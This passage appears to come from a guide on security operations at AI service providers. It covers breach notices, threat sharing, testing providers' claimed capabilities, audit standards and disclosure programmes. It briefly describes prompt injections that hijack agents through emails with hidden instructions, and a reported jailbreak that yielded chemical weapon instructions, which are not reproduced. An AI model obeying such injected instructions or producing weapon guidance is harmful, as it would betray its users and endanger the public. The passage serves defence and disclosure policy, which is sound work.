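Customers read an incident notice to find out what to do, but a notice can comply with both NIS2 and California's breach law without being useful to them. NIS2 requires companies to tell customers what they can do about a significant threat that may affect them, and the California law prescribes headings such as "What Happened" and "What You Can Do".

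| Part | Too vague to use | What the bookkeeper's firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Unauthorised activity in our environment" | An intruder read stored prompts from your account on 6 December between 2:10 and 7:40 UTC |
| Data | "Some customer data" | 5,870 requests, listed on your account page |
| Keys | "Consider rotating credentials" | Replace the access key ending in 4f9c today, then the mail password that appears in a prompt from 19 November |
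| Evidence | Nothing | Save your mail server's login records from 6 December onwards |
| Unknowns | "Our investigation is ongoing" | We haven't checked uploaded files yet, and will write again by Thursday at 17:00 |
| Help | "Contact support" | A case number and a phone line that a member of the response team answers |

The most important part of the notice is the exact list of exposed keys. The 4,000 accounts sent about 24 million requests in 30 days. The scanner misses a working credential in one of every 10,000 requests, so the stored prompts contain about 2,400 of them. If the provider tells all 4,000 customers to replace every credential, each will face days of work and many will put it off. The provider should run a second scanner with different rules over the stolen text and tell each customer what it found, as Cursor did with its lists. It should also say that the list may be incomplete.

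A breach notice sent by email should identify each key by only its last four characters, because email isn't safe for sending the whole key. Criminals also imitate these notices, so the provider should post the same text on the customer's account page and never ask anyone to reply with a password.

Many customers have to file their own reports. *Notification of data breaches*, from Greece's data protection authority (HDPA), lists what a GDPR report needs, including the breach's nature, scope, cause and consequences, the categories of people affected, and the measures taken. The provider can put its share of these facts in one document, so that the 2,400 EU customers don't each have to ask for them before Thursday noon.

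### Early and incomplete, or late and certain

An early notice will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the provider warns all 4,000 customers on Monday and learns on Thursday that the intruder read only 1,000 accounts. If replacing keys takes each customer two hours, 3,000 customers have spent 6,000 hours unnecessarily, and some will take the next warning less seriously.

Waiting until Thursday would have saved that work, but the thief would have had three more days with the other 1,000 customers' keys. In the Dragos experiment, a thief tried stolen keys within hours. A thief with one working key can do the key's owner far more harm than two hours of work would, so the early notice is clearly better for anyone who has a key to replace.

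The case for early notice is less clear when people can do nothing with the news. A supplier whose name and invoice number appear in the stolen mail can't change either, and a vague warning will only worry her. If the mail didn't include her bank details or passwords, the firm can reasonably wait a few days, within the legal deadlines, until it knows what the thief saw.

A provider also has a good reason to wait a few hours before going public, because an intruder who learns that staff have found him may copy faster or delete logs. The provider can use those hours to close the way in, but it shouldn't stretch them into days. If customers' keys are at risk, it should warn those customers privately in the meantime.

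Companies often delay because they fear that an early statement will count against them in court. The laws give them some protection. Under NIS2, notifying doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, although a customer can still sue over the weak security that let the thief in. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. California punishes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company can comply with all these rules by separating what it knows from what it hasn't checked.

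### Sharing findings, and why companies hold back

An attack on one provider usually works on others. When the invented provider found the email from the false "auditor", it could have sent other companies the attacker's address, the hidden instruction, the time it first saw them and how sure it was. None of this identifies a customer. A competitor that got this information within the hour could have searched its own agents' records before the next wave of emails.

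The largest American developers agreed in 2025 to share information on threats and weaknesses through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The NIS2 directive requires governments to support voluntary sharing of attack methods, near misses and technical signs of an intrusion, and lets companies it does not cover take part. Companies it does cover must tell their authority when they join or leave a sharing group.

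Companies withhold details of incidents for several reasons, some of them good. Describing how staff caught one attacker helps the next attacker avoid detection. Contracts may forbid sharing any information about a customer. Lawyers worry that a frank message will be used as evidence in a lawsuit, or that regular contact between competitors will look like collusion. A sales director may not want rivals to know about the breach.

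The strongest reason for caution in sharing lists of banned customers is that it can harm people who have done nothing wrong. At the mistake rates assumed earlier, the provider wrongly bans seven customers a week. If it sent its list to four other providers and they all acted on it, those seven people would lose five services each, and a successful appeal to one company wouldn't restore the other four. Providers should share technical indicators freely, but share names only for serious confirmed harm. Shared names should have an expiry date, and providers should be required to pass on corrections.

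Companies also hesitate to tell governments more than they must. NIS2 lets any company report voluntarily and forbids governments from imposing extra duties on it for doing so. But if a NIS2 authority supervising the company later finds that the company's failings may have led to a reportable data breach, it must inform the data protection authority. The company can't be fined under both NIS2 and the GDPR for the same conduct, which reduces the risk. In California and New York, critical safety incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

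This confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but prevents others from learning from the incidents. California will publish anonymised summaries once a year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Under NIS2, member states send summaries to the EU's cybersecurity agency every three months, and the agency reports its findings to national authorities every six months. These reports may help lawmakers, but they come far too late to help stop an attack that moves between providers in a day.

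States could pass reports to each other faster. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending them securely through a platform that financial regulators already have. A shared store of unpublished weaknesses would be worth attacking, so the states would have to limit who can read it, as SB 53 already requires for reports on developers' internal use of their models.

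The invented provider decides in advance what it will share. Within an hour of confirming an attack, the incident lead may send attackers' addresses, malicious text and file fingerprints to the provider's sharing group without asking anyone. The reporting lead and a lawyer must approve sharing anything that could identify a customer.

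## Testing whether a provider has the capabilities it claims

The invented provider promises to switch off a stolen key within 15 minutes and its agent's email tool within 10. A customer can't rely much on either promise until someone has tested it. The provider's staff, its customers or an outside assessor can check such promises with six kinds of test, ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

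**Reading documents** takes an afternoon and shows whether the provider has thought about a problem, set a limit and made someone responsible. Gaps are especially useful to find. For example, an incident plan with no night-time phone number for the cloud company will probably fail at night. Questionnaires also count as documents, since the provider usually fills them in itself. The one that comes with the AI Controls Matrix has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review, and a good writer could answer them all convincingly even if the provider had changed nothing in its systems.

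**Inspecting records** takes a few days and shows whether people did what the documents describe. An assessor might take 25 names from the payroll's list of people who left last year and check when each one lost their login. The assessor should choose the names, because the security team would be tempted to pick cases it handled well. Records can't show how staff would handle something that hasn't happened yet.

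**Planting decoy credentials** costs very little. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) described a way to create decoy Amazon keys in bulk, each with an alarm attached. A tester can use a decoy and time the response, or leave it for a real intruder. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes an attacker who triggered an alert by checking whether a decoy key worked, which let staff contain the intrusion within minutes. Atlassian suggests storing a decoy with a supplier to detect a breach there, much as Dragos did with its baited prompts. An untouched decoy proves little, because an intruder may have missed it or recognised it.

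A provider can rehearse an incident through a tabletop discussion or a live drill. A discussion may reveal that two people each expect the other to call the regulator. In a live drill, staff switch off the email tool, which also tests whether the switch works. If staff know the date, the drill shows how a well-rested team performs at its best, so the provider should hold at least one drill a year at night without warning. A drill that starts with a phone call announcing an attack doesn't test whether staff would have noticed the attack themselves.

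**Hiring attackers** shows how the defences work together against people who adapt. It takes weeks of specialists' time. In some tests the provider should give them a supplier's valid credential, since Uber's alerts didn't fire when an intruder used one. If the attackers get in, the provider learns of at least one route to close, but if they fail, it learns only that this team couldn't get in with the time and rules it had. The rules often forbid going through suppliers or the help desk, though real attackers use both.

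**An independent audit** is the broadest test and can include all the others. Its main advantage is that the buyer doesn't have to take the provider's word. But the provider usually pays the auditor and chooses what the audit covers, and the findings describe a past period. Some audits are becoming compulsory. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July that Illinois has mandated safety audits for frontier AI.

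### Five measures and how to flatter them

Tests are easier to compare if everyone calculates the results in the same way.

| Measure | Formula | How to improve the figure without improving security |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time staff or software recognised the attack − time of the attacker's first action | Leave out attacks that nobody found |
| Time to revoke a key everywhere | Time the last system stopped accepting the key − time staff judged it stolen | Stop the clock when an engineer clicks "revoke" |
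| Share of systems that log | Systems whose test event reached the log store ÷ all systems on the cloud company's bill | Leave forgotten machines out of the total |
| Share of planted attacks found | Planted attacks found ÷ all planted attacks | Plant easy attacks, or ones the detector has already seen |
| Wrongly suspended accounts | Suspensions found to be mistaken ÷ all suspensions rechecked | Count only successful appeals, or divide by all accounts |

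A buyer should ask what share of planted attacks the provider's staff find within a fixed time limit, rather than the average time to detect, because the average leaves out attacks they never find. Suppose testers plant 20 attacks, and staff find 16 of them in five minutes each but miss the other four. The average time to detect is five minutes, which looks excellent even though four attackers would still be inside. The share found within 15 minutes is 80%, which accounts for the four misses.

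Reported revocation times can be too short because many services let each machine cache valid keys to avoid looking them up for every request. If an engineer revokes a stolen key after two minutes and the machines cache valid keys for 20, the thief may have 22 minutes to use it, even though the dashboard shows two. To measure the real time, a tester keeps sending requests with the key to every region until all of them refuse it.

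A 15-minute response, even if the provider achieves it, is too slow for a key that someone publishes by accident. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company opened 75 private code repositories containing live Amazon keys to the public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. Outsiders took about six minutes to notice. Software should therefore start revoking published keys without waiting for a person.

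The other measures depend heavily on what the provider divides by. If 190 of 200 machines send logs, the true share is 95%, but a provider whose inventory omits the other ten can report 100%. The detector in the earlier example wrongly suspended 35 accounts a week and correctly suspended two. The provider could accurately say either that it wrongly suspends 0.07% of its accounts a week or that 95% of its suspensions are mistakes, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

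The share of attacks found and the share of mistaken suspensions should come from the same week and the same detector settings. Otherwise staff can make the detector strict for the attack test and lenient while they count mistaken suspensions.

### What 300 caught attacks prove

Suppose testers plant 300 attacks and the provider catches every one. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of 300 catches in a row is (1 − *m*)^300. The highest miss rate that would still produce such a run one time in twenty is the solution of

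(1 − *m*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of such attacks, but not that it misses none. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit.

| Attempts, all successful | True failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
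| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second row applies to the assessor who checked 25 former employees. If the company disabled all 25 logins on time, it could still be disabling logins late for one in nine employees who leave.

This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent and resemble real ones. Three hundred rewordings of the same hidden instruction are closer to one independent attack than to 300. Testers could instead plant ten attacks of each of 30 kinds, but catching all ten of one kind is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 26% for that kind. Attackers reuse whatever works, so they will soon favor the kinds the provider misses most, and it will miss a larger share of attacks than its average miss rate suggests.

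### How assessors test a service under the Chinese standard

China's GB/T 45654-2025 is unusually specific about how to test a service. Its Appendix B, which CSET translates in full, gives reference methods with sample sizes and pass marks. The main tests cover what the model writes.

| What assessors test | Question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of 31 listed risks | At least 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of them |
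| Whether the model refuses what it should | At least 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | At least 500 questions, on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Assessors should update the question banks at least once a month. They also check training data. People review at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

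A sample of 1,000 is large enough to catch a bad model, but it can't separate models close to the pass mark. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is exactly 90% would pass about half the time, and one with a true rate of about 88% would pass one time in twenty. The uncertainty is greater with 300 questions. A model that refuses 285 of them scores 95%, but its true refusal rate could be as low as about 92%.

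A model can pass even if one in ten of its answers to these questions contains a listed risk. The rate in ordinary traffic should be far lower, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers. The 90% threshold also applies to the model's raw output, before the service's filters remove anything. However, the standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then retest it. If those questions also appear in the assessment, the model may score well only because it has learned to answer them.

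The appendix is much less demanding about security operations. To assess how a service monitors its inputs for attacks, assessors read its monitoring rules, its plan for detecting malicious input and its logs. They also interview the monitoring staff and check that the complaints channel works, but they don't have to send an attack to see whether it triggers an alarm. A provider that takes a week to notice a stolen key could still pass every test in the appendix.

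### What auditors check under the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and the Alliance publishes separate auditing guidelines for each role. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover most of the capabilities in the preceding sections. Auditors check that the provider stores credentials securely, has a policy for rotating them and keeps them out of logs. They also check that alerts reach the right people and that nobody can change a log record without detection. They look for regular incident response exercises that include attacks such as prompt injection, and for records of the gaps found and what staff did about them.

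One of the best steps an auditor can take is to get a complete list of the models the provider built or changed during the period and compare it with the logs of training jobs before picking a sample to examine. This makes it harder for the provider to hide a model by leaving it off the list.

Most of the work consists of interviews and records, though, and the guidelines leave much to the auditor's judgement. They call for a "representative sample" of models without giving a size. The auditor confirms that the provider collects incident metrics and acts on them, but has no target to compare them with. A provider that revokes keys in four minutes and one that takes four hours could both satisfy this control, so a buyer who cares about the difference has to ask for the figures.

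The hypothetical provider would use the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*. One check is whether the release process includes audit steps, such as a security scan before each new version goes live.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

Buyers often ask first for a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* explains that having one can decide who wins a contract with a large company or a government. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and includes the auditor's tests and any exceptions. An ISO/IEC certificate confirms only that a company has a working management system for security (27001) or AI (42001), within the scope it chose. None of these documents shows that attackers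 can't get in.

LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway, displayed SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 on its website when attackers put credential-stealing malware into two of its releases on 24 March 2026. Zhu (2026) writes in *SOC 2 Won't Save You From Supply Chain Attacks* that the malware was available for three hours and that LiteLLM has 3.4 million downloads a day. At an even pace, about 425,000 downloads would have occurred in that time, though not all of them of the two bad releases. Zhu's company sells a competing approach to security, but the timing does show a limit of certificates, since an annual audit has almost no chance of noticing a problem that lasts three hours.

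The certificates themselves were also in question. LiteLLM had obtained them through Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. According to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026), Delve faced accusations of generating fake data and using auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied this. TechInformed reports that Delve said independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and that it later offered free new audits. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* describes a second case. Two breaches are weak evidence about the quality of the audits, because Delve claimed more than 1,000 customers and some of them would probably have had incidents even if the audits were sound.

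Even a careful audit might not have prevented the attack on LiteLLM. SOC 2 is supposed to cover a company's rules for the software it depends on, but a malicious package can get past reasonable rules. A certified provider may also have a breach in a system the audit didn't cover, or one caused by a single failure of a control that worked in every sampled case. LiteLLM has since changed compliance companies and announced its new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

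A certificate still gives a buyer some assurance that the provider removes former employees' logins and reviews its suppliers, which many small companies don't do reliably. The buyer should read the full report, starting with its scope, dates, exceptions and the list of things the auditor assumes customers will do themselves.

### Receiving reports from outsiders

Researchers and customers will find flaws that the provider's own tests miss, and they need somewhere to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for such reports. A provider can set one up in an hour with a monitored address and a `security.txt` file, which lists the contact details in a standard place on its website.

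Researchers also need to know that the provider won't sue them. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules, such as using their own accounts and stopping if they see someone else's data. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs reward programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing. In July, five security agencies from four countries issued joint guidance on running a disclosure programme, which includes safe-harbour wording, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). A safe harbour binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who strays into a supplier's systems may have no protection.

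Rewards attract more reports, including bad ones that someone has to read. Piao and colleagues found that, of 33 programmes that publish their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more and four paid less. A small provider can start without rewards if it answers reports quickly and credits the people who send them.

Repair time runs from when a report of a flaw arrives until the fix is live. The average repair time for closed reports looks good if staff close the easy ones and leave the hard ones open, so the provider should also publish the age of its oldest open report. Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and report 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and knew that 629 of them, or about 12%, had been fixed. Many of those projects depend on volunteers, and some may have fixed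 flaws without telling Anthropic. A company that charges for its service has less excuse for slow repairs. The invented provider answers every report within two working days and fixes serious flaws in the live service within 72 hours.

### Is a harmful answer a vulnerability?

Companies agree that a flaw is a vulnerability if it lets one customer read another's data, but they disagree about jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found 11 mentions of jailbreaks in companies' policies, and only three accepted them as reportable flaws. Google excluded them, arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. Other companies objected that they couldn't reproduce the results or saw no measurable effect on security.

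OpenAI (2026) opened a programme in March for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It accepts prompt injections that hijack another person's agent, but leaves jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns. An injection has to work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold makes reports easy to check, but it is too high for attacks by email, which can do harm even at a 1% success rate. A better rule would accept any success rate that the researcher can demonstrate in a stated number of attempts.

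Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that developers should accept jailbreak reports year-round. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to confidentiality agreements that never expire. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that reliably extracts detailed information about biological threats, but participants may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking pays nothing, but it requires no such agreement and lets researchers warn other developers.

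Google's argument works for a rude poem, which harms nobody outside the conversation, but not for weapon instructions, whose victims would be people who never used the service. Providers still need a way to rank reports, because treating every bad answer as a vulnerability would fill their staff's time with harmless ones. Anthropic has proposed a scale for jailbreaks related to hacking that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Quartz (2026) lists its four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it does so, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it.

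The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a report to one of them leaves the others exposed. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) describes FLARE-AI, a free tool meant to send one report to everyone affected. At launch it was still a demonstration and reached only a few organisations. Until such a system works, the invented provider takes every kind of report at one address, and its staff decide whether the security team or the misuse team should handle it, so that researchers don't have to work out whether a flaw counts as a "vulnerability" before anyone will read their report.

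### Questions for a buyer

A buyer can run some tests without the provider's help. It can create a key, disable it and time how long it keeps working, or set a $5 spending cap and try to spend $10. Other tests depend on what the provider shows the buyer, and the provider may reasonably remove other customers' names and technical details from that material. The buyer should keep the answers it gets, because under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, its own auditors will look at how it assesses its suppliers.

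| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does your audit cover the product we are buying? | The full report, with its scope, dates and exceptions |
| How long does a revoked key keep working? | Times from the last four tests in every region, including the slowest |
| What stops a thief from running up our bill? | A test key that stops at its cap, and a contract stating who pays above it |
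| Which of your systems don't send logs? | Test events received, compared with the cloud company's bill |
| Which planted attacks did you miss last year? | The test results, with the kinds of attack and the date of each repair |
| How many customers did you suspend by mistake? | A recheck of randomly chosen suspensions, including ones nobody appealed |
| Who can stop your agent from sending email at 3 a.m.? | The staff rota and the timed record of an unannounced night drill |
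| What did the last attackers you hired manage to reach? | Their summary, the rules they worked under and the results of a retest |
| Who has read our prompts? | The access log for our account, with a case number for each entry |
| Which other companies receive our text, and how long do they keep it? | A list of suppliers with their contract terms, and results from decoys sent to them |
| How soon will you tell us about a breach? | A deadline in the contract, and a sample notice that names keys and data |
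| How do outsiders report a flaw, and how quickly do you fix it? | The published policy, repair times and the age of the oldest open report |
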